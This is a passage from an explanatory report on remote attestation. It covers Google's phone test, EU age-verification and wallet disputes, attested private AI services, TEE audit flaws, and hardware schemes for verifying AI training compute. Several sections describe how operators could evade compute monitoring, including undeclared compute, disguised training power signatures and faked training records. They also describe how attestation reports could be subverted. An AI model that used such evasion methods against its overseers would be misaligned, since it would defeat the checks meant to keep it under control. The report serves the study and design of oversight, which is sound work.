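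As Rescorla argued about Google's WEI proposal, an attacker can simply buy phones, so the cost of fraud depends on how many tests Google allows per phone.

In July 2026 the EFF condemned the test as "every bit as bad" as WEI. It argued that the test would make it much easier for services to reject people who use independent versions of Android, which they often do to avoid Google's data collection. Google had earlier used illegal contracts to keep rival versions of Android off phones, and the EFF argued that it was now reinforcing that exclusion by technical means.

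Google's help page describes a more limited test, which it calls experimental, and says that anyone who cannot complete it will be offered visual and audio puzzles. The test works on iPhones and iPads with iOS 15 or later, and on Android devices with a recent version of Google Play Services, the background software that many Android apps use to reach Google. The page does not list certification as a requirement. GrapheneOS confirms that the test currently works on phones running its system if the owner installs Google's software in a restricted form. People who have removed Google's software entirely cannot pass the test.

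Comparing the current test to WEI therefore overstates the similarity. WEI would have attested the device the visitor was browsing on, whereas a phone that scans a QR code provides no evidence about the desktop browser. But the test goes further than WEI in that Windows and Linux users may need a suitable phone to pass it, and it may let Google connect a desktop visit to that phone.

GrapheneOS expects Google to require a hardware-backed check later. Google could do this without asking websites to change anything, just as it tightened Play Integrity without asking app developers. For now, people who cannot use the phone test can solve the puzzles instead, but nothing obliges Google to keep offering them. AI systems are getting better at solving them, which gives Google a reason to remove them.

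### The European age check

The European Union is developing an app that lets people prove they are over a certain age without giving a website their name, date of birth or identity document. A provider checks a person's age once and puts a credential on their phone. The app then uses the credential to answer websites' requests for proof of age. The project publishes its code so that governments and companies can build their own versions.

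The maintainers want to prevent people from copying credentials. If the credential and its key were ordinary files, one adult could post them online and thousands of teenagers could pass as that adult. The project therefore ties each credential to a key in the phone's secure hardware. A copied credential is useless without that key, and the key cannot leave the phone. (An adult can still lend a child the phone.)

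A user objected that this would make it harder to support open systems. A maintainer answered that hardware-bound attestation was "a requirement of this project, not an implementation detail we can simply drop", Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) reported in August. The maintainer invited proposals for other designs and promised a security review.

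A GrapheneOS phone can also keep a key in secure hardware, so this requirement differs from requiring Play Integrity, though people often confuse the two. The project's specification requires apps to use such hardware where it is available, but leaves Play Integrity, App Attest and similar checks to whoever deploys an app. One country could therefore accept GrapheneOS while another refused it.

A user also needs an approved app, because the providers that issue credentials are expected to accept only apps on a list maintained by the European Commission. A volunteer can download, improve and compile the code, but the resulting app may not receive a credential, even on a certified phone. The Commission's list would be more accountable to the public than Google's, but it would exclude home-built software in much the same way.

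The political objection is that Europeans would depend on American companies to use public services. According to an early description, the project planned to check devices with Play Integrity and App Attest. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, the developer TheLastProject urged the project to drop that plan, arguing that it would deepen the EU's dependence on American technology and increase US control over the internet.

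The dispute extends to Europe's digital identity wallets, apps that will hold official documents. In February 2025, users asked the developers of the EU's own wallet app to remove Play Integrity, reporting that it shut out LineageOS, GrapheneOS and older phones. *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes Danny Lämmerhirt's warning that building these services into public infrastructure could make society dependent on private companies and serve those companies' interests.

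Governments have a security reason to be strict. A stolen identity credential could do more damage than a stolen proof of age, and Germany's wallet documentation, which Tsai quotes, requires protection against attackers of a specified strength. An agency could meet that requirement without relying on a single company's verdict, but it would have to write its own test and maintain it for every phone its citizens use, while Play Integrity and App Attest are already available on most of those phones.

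The age check may soon affect many more people. According to *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026), the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act in September 2026. The act would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, and make identity wallets the long-term way to pass them. Desktop Linux users could still scan a code with a supported phone. Anyone without such a phone would need each service to offer another way to pass.

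### How an optional signal becomes a requirement

Google says that Play Integrity is "an optional developer service" and does not block anyone. This is accurate, and it helps explain how the exclusions spread. Google issues verdicts, and thousands of companies and agencies decide whether to require a pass.

Requiring a device check often costs a single company little. Suppose a bank's app has a million customers, each worth €50 a year, and 4,000 of them have phones that fail the check. If the bank refuses those phones and all 4,000 customers leave, it loses €200,000 a year. Preventing a little fraud could cover that, and many of the customers would probably stay and use a bank card or a second phone. If the bank demanded the strong verdict and 150,000 customers failed, it could lose €7.5 million a year. The bank therefore has reason to choose a test that excludes few people, and those few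 have little influence over the decision.

GrapheneOS users' losses add up across companies. Suppose a user relies on ten apps, and each developer independently has a 20% chance of requiring certification. The chance that all ten apps work is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even if eight out of ten developers leave the check optional, most such users will lose an app they need. Some will buy a certified phone, which shrinks the excluded group and makes it easier for the next company to require certification.

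Reversing the process is harder because GrapheneOS has to persuade each company separately to accept its keys, and each can say someone else is responsible. Google leaves the choice to developers. ASN's support staff referred to Wero's security requirements, while Volkswagen cited Android standards. GrapheneOS says it has identified contractors responsible for blocking it at banks and government bodies, and has suggested someone could sue them under EU law.

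A requirement can also become stricter without the company that imposed it changing anything. A bank that required the device verdict in 2023 may have accepted that some modified phones would pass. In May 2025, Google made that verdict depend on hardware, so the bank's existing rule began to exclude more people.

Attestation often becomes unavoidable when an older alternative disappears. At least one ASN customer reported that the older iDEAL payment route still worked on GrapheneOS after the newer Wero route failed. EPI plans to replace iDEAL completely by the end of 2027.

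## AI services that prove how they handle user data

When someone asks an AI model in a data centre to summarise their messages, the company's server has to read them. End-to-end encryption normally keeps a service from reading what passes through it, but it can't do that when the service has to work on the text. Users had to rely on the company's promise about what happened to their data next. In 2024, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a system meant to replace that promise with evidence. The post explains that such promises are hard to check because a new software version might accidentally start logging private data, or an engineer might copy some from a live server during an outage, and no outsider could tell.

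Apple, Meta and Google now have servers that attest to a user's device what software they are running before the device sends anything private. The customer's device checks the company's machine, whereas in the browser and phone disputes companies wanted to check their customers' machines. The machine's owner still can't make it misreport its software, which was Schoen's complaint about PCs in 2003, but here the customer benefits from that restriction. If owners could override the attestation, Apple could run software that recorded every request and have its servers report the approved version.

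### One request to Apple

Suppose Ben asks his iPhone about a long medical letter, and the question needs a larger model than the phone can run.

1. The phone prepares a single-use credential, based on a blind signature like those in Privacy Pass. It shows that the request is legitimate without identifying Ben.
2. The phone contacts Apple's data centre through a relay run by another company, which hides Ben's network address. Apple's load balancer, which shares out the work, replies with a short list of servers that are probably free.
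3. The phone checks each server's certificate and measurement. The measurement must match a software release in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request, then encrypts the key to it separately for each server that passed. Engineers call this "wrapping" the key.
5. A server unwraps the key, reads the letter, runs the model and returns the answer. It then deletes Ben's data.

Suppose the log contains releases 29 and 31, and the three servers on Ben's list report releases 29, 31 and 55. The phone wraps the key for the first two servers only, so the third couldn't read the letter even if it obtained the encrypted copy.

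A matching measurement is reassuring only if the approved software protects Ben's data. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so engineers can get only a fixed set of reviewed logs and statistics. Each server also changes its disk encryption keys whenever it restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

The hardware needs a different kind of evidence. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer watching. A signature cannot show that people did these inspections carefully, so Apple's *SOC 3* (2025), a conventional audit report, covers the controls on how Apple prepares the servers.

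Ben's phone does the checking, and Apple also writes the phone's software. The check protects Ben well against a careless engineer, a hacker in the data centre or an unannounced change to the servers, but much less against Apple itself, which could change the phone's software to skip the check. Apple would then have to send the altered software to phones, where researchers might find it.

### Preventing an attack on one person

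Attestation would do little for Ben if an attacker had broken into one genuine server and could send his requests there. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might break into one (see "What happens when attestations are forged"). It tries to keep the attacker from choosing whose requests reach that server, a defence it calls target diffusion. The load balancer can't identify who sent a request, and each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers.

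Suppose there are 1,000 servers, each request goes to a list of five, and the load balancer uses all of them equally. One compromised server can then decrypt 0.5% of requests. If Ben makes 20 requests a week, the chance that it can read at least one of them is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over a year, the chance rises to more than 99%. Target diffusion therefore makes it hard to spy on Ben in particular, but an attacker who kept a server compromised for a year would probably see something from most regular users. The attacker would not automatically know whose data it was, though a medical letter may well contain the patient's name.

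### What has to accompany the measurement

Approved software can still contain weaknesses or backdoors, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes. A hospital approving software for its own laptops can ask the supplier for details, but Ben has never seen Apple's server software, so other people need a way to examine it for him.

Apple adds the measurement of every release to a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without being detected. Logs like this commonly use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one hash is left. Changing any entry changes the final hash, so anyone who saved the earlier one can detect the tampering. Showing that a particular entry is among a million takes only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

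The log prevents a company from secretly giving one user a special version of its software. Trusted Computing Group considers the case of a government forcing a provider to install compromised software. Even then, the provider would have to list that version where everyone could see that it existed.

Outsiders also need to be able to inspect the software that the hash identifies. Apple promises to publish every release in binary form, the machine code that the servers run, within 90 days of logging it or once relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. A bad release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could inspect it. The threat of discovery deters Apple from cheating but doesn't protect people who use the service in the meantime.

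Apple publishes source code for only some security-critical parts. Source code is easier to read than binaries, but Gloria Z explains that small differences between build machines often produce a binary that doesn't match the measured hash. Developers usually address this by pinning every tool and outside component to a specific hash. Some instead have a trusted service, such as GitHub Actions, build the program and sign a statement of where it came from, but users must then trust another company.

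Inspection does find problems. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) reproduces Apple's notice of a flaw in its server software that might have let an attacker with a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. In August, Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026) reported that Drinor Selmanaj had received a reward for a flaw that let an attacker write files with full privileges and redirect the system's usage data. The two accounts may describe the same flaw. Phones would have accepted a flawed release because Apple had approved it. Apple had invited this kind of research and set up a virtual laboratory for it, which SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* describes.

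The old release stays in the log after a flaw is fixed, so an operator could go back to it and still pass the check. WhatsApp's design deals with this by giving each log entry an expiry date and having phones reject anything on a revocation list, which Meta updates every three hours.

### How Meta's and Google's systems differ

WhatsApp's Private Processing can summarise unread messages or suggest replies. Google's Private AI Compute does similar work for features on Pixel phones. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised October 2026) and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describe the designs.

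| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips, and since 2026 also Intel, Nvidia and Google chips | AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips |
| Who runs the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| What outsiders can examine | Every binary and some source code | Binaries, if Meta considers the researcher eligible | Hashes of binaries. Hired auditors also get binaries and source code |
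| Who hides the user's network address | An outside relay | Fastly | Outside relays |

Meta relies more on other companies. It doesn't make the processors, and Cloudflare signs each log entry with a consecutive number, so an entry signed in secret should leave a gap in the public sequence. But this is a simple log, not a Merkle tree, so users depend more on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Meta's threat model also excludes collusion between Meta and its hardware suppliers.

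WhatsApp users can export a report of what they sent and which servers handled it. It includes AMD's and Cloudflare's signatures, which a researcher can verify without trusting the app. The report can't prove that the app sent nothing elsewhere.

Meta keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) private but logs their hashes. Users can thus learn that everyone receives the same instructions without seeing them.

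Some data also leaves the protected area by design. When a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, the model can write up to five web searches of 100 characters each, and the TEE sends them unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the user the exact searches and lets them turn the feature off. But the searches can total 500 characters, which is enough to describe an illness. Attestation can confirm that the approved search program is running, but the user has to decide whether to accept what that program does.

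Google made the least available to outsiders when it launched its system in November 2025. The phone checks a front-end server, which then connects to the servers running the model. Google checks those servers against its own internal list of acceptable measurements. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 21 person-days reviewing the architecture and another 64 on selected components. Publishing only hashes commits Google to particular binaries and preserves evidence for later, but it doesn't let the public look for a backdoor. Google said future releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

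Google also makes the AI chips, runs the servers and writes the list. Trusted Computing Group notes that customers are better protected when the chip's maker and the cloud operator are separate companies, because an attacker would then need both to collude. Apple's original system has the same weakness as Google's. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would extend to Google's data centres, where the most sensitive components must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a public-style ledger of all the Google hardware involved, and nobody can alter it undetected. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

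Other AI companies have taken up the idea. Gloria Z lists Tinfoil's private AI service among those already in use and also draws on design material from Anthropic. But an ordinary connection to Anthropic's Claude models does not offer this protection. In Gloria Z's example, someone runs an AI agent inside a rented TEE but has it send prompts to Claude, so Anthropic can read the prompts even though the cloud provider can't.

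### What the WhatsApp audit found

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from twelve weeks of work, eight of them high severity. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four of the most instructive issues.

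| Gap | What it made possible | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded a settings file after taking its measurement | An insider could make it run extra code, while the report still matched | Accept only harmless characters and reject dangerous settings |
| The measurement left out tables describing the machine's hardware | The host could invent a device with access to protected memory | Check the tables during start-up |
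| The phone believed the firmware's own account of its security updates | Old, vulnerable firmware could claim to be current | Read the update level from AMD's signed certificate |
| The report contained no random number from the phone | An attacker who broke into a TEE once could reuse its report indefinitely | Include a fresh number from each connection |

The missing random number is the nonce from the hospital example. Without it, a brief break-in could have become a permanent one, because an attacker could have set up a fake server anywhere and shown WhatsApp users a genuine but old report.

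The first two gaps matter most for anyone who wants to rely on attestation for other purposes. Suppose a program sends a copy of each message to whatever address its settings file contains, and sends no copies if the address is blank. If the measurement covers only the program, the register reads 29 whether or not an address is filled in, so someone could expose users' messages without breaking the hash function or stealing a key. Trail of Bits recommends measuring every input that matters and treating everything else as hostile.

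Tinfoil tries to close this kind of gap. According to Gloria Z, its measurement includes a configuration file and a small program that runs first, enforces the file's requirements, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the report.

The audits also found problems outside the measurement. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that the attestation was not tied to Meta's own processors, so an attacker could have used any compromised AMD processor of the right type. Meta now publishes the identities of the machines it authorises. At first, the design did not check the Nvidia GPUs. Trail of Bits warned that changes to the keys used for anonymous access could reveal who made a request. In the current design, Fastly distributes those keys, which makes it harder for Meta to give one person a distinctive key. In a separate review for Meta, NCC Group (2025) found unnecessary network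 connections that a compromised host could have used to extract data, according to heise online.

By launch, Meta had fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and published its reasons. Trail of Bits attributed the flaws to how Meta had built the system rather than to the use of TEEs, but expected other companies to make similar mistakes. Full reproducibility was still a challenge. The result is encouraging for WhatsApp, but a service that has had no such audit may have several of these flaws and still produce valid attestation reports.

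### From privacy to safety

A regulator or business customer might also want an AI company to prove that it runs a particular model or that no request can avoid a safety filter. Gloria Z suggests building such proofs on the systems that companies already have for private AI. The company would add the filter to the attested software, and an auditor would ask the server for a report, as a user's phone does. The auditor could verify the filter without reading anyone's conversations.

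This might also ease the conflict between protecting privacy and preventing misuse. A company that can't see its users' prompts can't search them for signs that someone is planning a cyberattack. But a filter inside the TEE can, and it can pass suspicious conversations to a second attested system that decides what to do. Gloria Z adds that outsiders could use the same method to check that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

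Each claim requires more than a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers.

| Claim | What the attestation must cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This model wrote the answer | Weights, the software that runs them, system prompt and settings | Whether the model is safe |
| Every request went through the filter | The filter, its thresholds and the code that routes requests to it | How much the filter misses |
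| The model got this score on a safety test | Weights, test questions, scoring program and settings | Whether the test measures the danger |
| The tested model is the one in use | Matching measurements from the test and the live service | Whether people use it in ways the test did not cover |

Some of this already happens for other reasons. WhatsApp's log has separate entries for the model, the system prompts and the thresholds for what Meta calls integrity checks.

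Even identifying the weights takes care. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed hashing scheme could give two very different models the same hash. For example, a company that wants to hide its model's structure might sort the weights before hashing them. A tiny model might multiply its two inputs by 2 and −1 and add the results. For inputs of 3 and 1, the answer is 5. Swapping the weights changes the answer to −1, but the sorted list and its hash stay the same. A company could also compress the weights after hashing them to make the model run faster, and the hash would then describe a different model from the one users get.

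Even a perfect hash would only identify a model's weights, not show whether the model is safe. Experts can often work out what a program will do by reading its source code, but nobody can reliably do that with billions of weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash but may have no noticeable effect on the model. The same weights can also be harmless with one system prompt and dangerous with another, or with the filter switched off.

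Connecting the hash to behaviour therefore requires tests. If a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 test prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million such prompts would produce about 30,000 harmful answers. Attestation can usefully show that the company ran the 1,000 tests and reported the result honestly, but reducing the uncertainty about the failure rate requires more tests.

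### Running a safety test inside a TEE

In an independent safety test, the developer doesn't want to give the auditor the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want to show the developer the questions, since the developer could train the model to answer them. The public has to trust whoever announces the score.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting the weights, the questions and the scoring program into a TEE together. The TEE runs the test, signs the result along with measurements of the inputs, and publishes it in a public registry. A user can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

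The speed of such a test depends on the method. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without relying on a chip maker's keys, but Gloria Z reports that it slows the model by several orders of magnitude. At 1,000 times slower, a one-hour test would take about six weeks. TEEs are far more practical, although research prototypes have mostly run small models on ordinary processors. Gloria Z expects private systems to remain somewhat more expensive because most AI software is designed for speed. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) promise "minimal performance impact" on the attested GPU machines that Google now rents out, but they give no measurements and have a commercial interest in the claim.

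Overhead matters less for a test than for a chat service. If a TEE made a one-hour test take ten hours, the developer would spend the extra nine hours only once per model version. A chat service with the same slowdown would need about ten times as much hardware every day.

Scale is a more serious obstacle. The largest models run across many GPUs, and the protected area has to include all of them and the connections between them. Meta acknowledges that when a model needs several GPUs, the links between them are unencrypted in its current Nvidia hardware. A passing report also covers only the software that produced it. The same machine could be running an untested model in a separate TEE, and ruling that out requires a different kind of evidence (see "Proposals to attest what AI chips compute").

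### How the old objections apply

Privacy was one of the main objections to attestation in consumer devices, but it is the reason these AI services use attestation. The unique keys that worried PC owners are useful here because servers have no privacy to protect. Apple can therefore certify each server individually, and Meta can publish a list of its authorised machines. Users still need protection from being recognised, so all three systems combine server attestation with relays and anonymous credentials.

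Lock-in moves to the chip vendors and to whoever writes the list of accepted software. WhatsApp's app has AMD's root key built in, so Meta can't move to Intel processors without updating the app. For a company of Meta's size, this is only an inconvenience. Apple, for example, extended its system from its own chips to those of three other companies in about two years. Smaller providers can also choose between suppliers, but there are only a few, and Nvidia supplies the GPUs for both WhatsApp's service and Apple's extension.

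Users have less choice than the companies. Apple states that its devices "will only trust PCC software that is cryptographically approved by Apple", wherever the servers are. An iPhone user can't have their phone send these requests to a university's server instead, even if that server runs published code and attests to it. Business customers have more choice. Google has released open-source tools for building an attested connection to an AI service, and some of its cloud customers can have Intel rather than Google verify the attestation of Google's machines.

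The user's app and device must still attest to the service. WhatsApp's servers require proof that a request comes from an authentic WhatsApp app, and Google's system authenticates the device. Someone who builds a modified app may therefore be unable to use the service, even if the servers prove how they handle user data. Meta has a reason to limit access, since every request uses expensive hardware, but it could do so with an anonymous token tied to an account, regardless of which app the person uses.

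Today, a provider that can't attest its servers loses some privacy-conscious customers but can still do business. Such providers would start to be excluded if large customers or regulators required attested servers. Suppose a health ministry allows hospitals to use AI on patient records only if the system runs in a TEE with a signed report. One hospital runs an open-weight model on four-year-old GPUs in its basement. The records never leave the building, but the GPUs have no attestation feature, so the hospital would have to buy new hardware or send the records to a cloud company.

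Open-source software could do well under such a rule if it ran on suitable hardware, because anyone can inspect it and compare a reproducible build with the measurement. Small developers can rent that hardware from Google. A list of approved hashes would be more of a problem, because if a hospital improved its copy of an open-source program, the new version would have a different measurement and would no longer be on the list, just as happens with modified versions of Android.

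The ministry could avoid most of this by requiring only evidence that nobody outside the hospital can read the records. A cloud company would need attestation to show this, because it owns the machine. A hospital using its own servers could show it with an ordinary security inspection.

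## Proposals to attest what AI chips compute

An attested safety test can show that a company tested the model it now offers, but not what other models the company may be training. A regulator limiting large training runs, or an inspector checking that a rival country had kept to a treaty, would need evidence about everything the chips did. Researchers have proposed several ways to get this evidence. Many are hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), functions built into AI chips or their firmware that report on or limit the use of the chips. Most of the proposals have not been built, and even if they worked perfectly, it would be hard to establish that the operator had reported all of its computing.

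### Shavit's snapshots and the 2024 reports

Training a model repeatedly adjusts its weights. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that the firmware on each AI chip periodically save a snapshot of the weights, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later read the logs of a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's training records (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for these checks and suggested that both sides agree on a neutral computer cluster to run them.

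Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips secretly uses 100 of them to train a model. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 100 is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

They then find a hash they can't account for using the developer's records. Deleting the snapshots doesn't help the developer, because the hash remains. But the scheme depends on the chip recording the hash, so it fails if the developer can replace the firmware.

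In January 2024, two American research organisations examined how far existing chips could support schemes to attest what they compute. RAND found that Nvidia's H100 already had keys fused in at the factory, secure boot, and counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Nvidia had designed the security features for cloud customers who share machines, and RAND warned that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

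In *Secure, Governable Chips*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full versions, and that it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies had started at once, they would have reached that point between mid-2029 and early 2032.

Both organisations also considered limiting how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could join thousands of chips into a training cluster. Training over slower connections has since weakened the case for this limit. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

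### Workload certificates and recomputation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete scheme, in which chips sign a workload certificate for each job. A certificate might record that a particular model came from particular code and data.

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it trains a model or runs one, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
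2. System software that the operator cannot replace compares this declaration with what the chips do.
3. The chips sign a record that links the result to its code, data and weights.
4. An inspector checks the signature and, if necessary, tests the logged data on a machine that keeps it confidential.

The second step is unsolved. An operator could encode a forbidden model's weights in output that looks harmless, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears as an input. The software would therefore have to recognise training from the computation itself, for example from the way chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights.

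Certificates for individual answers are no closer to use. They would tie each answer to the user's input, the model's weights and the TEE that ran it. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that they need research and development, and finds no company that sells them. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but those signatures cover only part of the process.

Recomputation relies less on the operator's chips. The inspector takes two neighbouring snapshots from a training run, repeats the training between them on trusted hardware, and compares the result with the later snapshot. Baker and colleagues want this to establish that the declared job produces the claimed result, and that the operator had no practical way to make a matching record without doing the job.

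The second is harder to establish. An operator could submit "training" code that loads finished weights hidden in the data file, and an inspector who ran the code would get exactly the claimed result. An operator could also join the records of two different runs, and a random sample would rarely include the point where they meet. To make such deception harder, inspectors could require verifiably random starting weights and data order. They could also run a quick test on every segment, such as checking whether the model has memorised its latest training data better than older data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these defences are heuristics and that someone may find a way around them.

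### FlexHEG and chips that need a licence

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would move the checking from the AI chip to a separate processor beside it. In the design that James Petrie and colleagues published in 2025, this "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and data transfer to and from it. The processor can count operations, hash the training data and apply whatever rules the parties have agreed on. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

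Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and support only simpler rules. Strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through one small processor.

Other designs make the chip stop unless it has a current licence. Under RAND's "offline licensing", a GPU whose licence expires would drop to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of processors Intel has already sold. Petrie has worked out a circuit for a stricter version:

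1. The chip generates a nonce.
2. The licensing authority signs the nonce together with an allowance of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its read-only memory, and adds the allowance to its balance.
4. Each computation reduces the balance, and the chip stops working when it reaches zero.

The nonce stops the operator from reusing last month's licence. Petrie would put about 10,000 copies of the circuit on each chip, so that an attacker could not bypass the licence by disabling one of them. At 40,000 transistors each, the copies would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who read keys from tiny changes in power use or disrupt the check with voltage spikes.

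### How ready the parts are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means that engineers could build a mechanism without new fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings most relevant here are these:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Currently deployable |
| Power readings, to find large clusters | Currently deployable |
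| Power readings, to identify AI training | Near-term |
| Attestation with the security features of today's chips | Near-term |
| Attestation strong enough to withstand a hostile government | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Training records that inspectors can recompute | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Chips that stop without a licence | Requires R&D |
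| Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Speculative |

A treaty would depend most on the mechanisms in the lower half of the table. Ansari also writes, citing Petrie and colleagues, that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support jobs that use more than one GPU. That claim is now too broad, because Meta's WhatsApp service allows for such jobs, but the service is still far from attesting a training run on thousands of GPUs.

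### The missing 1%

Completeness means assurance that the reports cover all the computing that took place. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100. Together they can do 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the operator leaves 1% of this undeclared, the hidden part does 10¹⁷ a second and reaches 10²⁴ operations in

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

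Chips rarely run at their peak speed, and at 40% of it the job would take about 290 days. The result would still be a substantial model. Ansari puts the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, at 5.8 × 10²³ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk.

An operator with 10,000 GPUs could run a hidden job on 1% of its compute by setting aside 100 GPUs or by using all of them for about 14 minutes a day. The certificates for the other 99% could all be genuine, so inspectors could check every signature and recompute any number of those jobs without finding an error. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. But inspectors can sample only the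 records that exist, so these checks can't rule out a job that was never recorded.

Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to notice a missing certificate.

| Method | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Secure counter | The chip numbers its certificates, so a deleted one leaves a gap | The chip issues a certificate for every job |
| Continuous memory | The chip keeps all its certificates in memory and never switches off | Proof of unbroken power, such as a password that inspectors supplied at start-up |
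| Compute accounting | Each certificate states how much computing the job took, and the total must match what the chips did | An independent figure for the total |
| Licensing | The chip slows down unless the authority confirms that it has received recent certificates | The operator cannot alter the chip |

The counter, the memory and the licence all require firmware that the operator can't replace. An operator could also connect unmonitored chips to monitored ones. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip require a signed certificate from its neighbours before working with them, but this wouldn't prevent an operator from running a separate cluster of only unmonitored chips.

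Compute accounting looks more independent, but it needs great precision. Inspectors can count the hours that the GPUs were available. To work out how many of those hours a declared job needed, they have to know how efficiently it could have run:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

The 10,000 GPUs provide 240,000 GPU-hours a day. At 40% efficiency, a declared job of 3.46 × 10²³ operations uses all of them. If the operator has secretly reached 42%, the job needs only about 228,600 GPU-hours, which leaves nearly 5% of the data centre's capacity free for undeclared work. To rule out a hidden 1%, the inspectors would have to know the best achievable efficiency to within half a percentage point. Baker and colleagues report that efficiency varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, hardware and software. They conclude that accounting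 from outside suits agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computation.

### Measuring the chips from outside

When Ansari's ratings appeared in April 2026, no published study had measured how often other work is mistaken for AI training in power readings. Several teams have since tested this.

The simplest approach uses counters that the chips already have. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and improved the classifier. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises that it had not been trained on.

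The operator's software reads these counters, so it could invent the numbers or replay old ones from a harmless job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They could separate training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings. Training stands out mainly because updating the weights causes a brief dip in power.

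Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The best one trained only a small set of added weights and mixed the updates with decoy requests. A classifier that had not been trained on this disguise detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and a test for the power dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors record the chip's current while it does the declared work, then look for later readings that don't match. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds. Some episodes lasted only five seconds.

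This is encouraging for the 1% problem. A secret job on 100 GPUs would occupy them fully, and a job spread over all 10,000 would still need minutes a day on each. Per-chip probes might detect either. But Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

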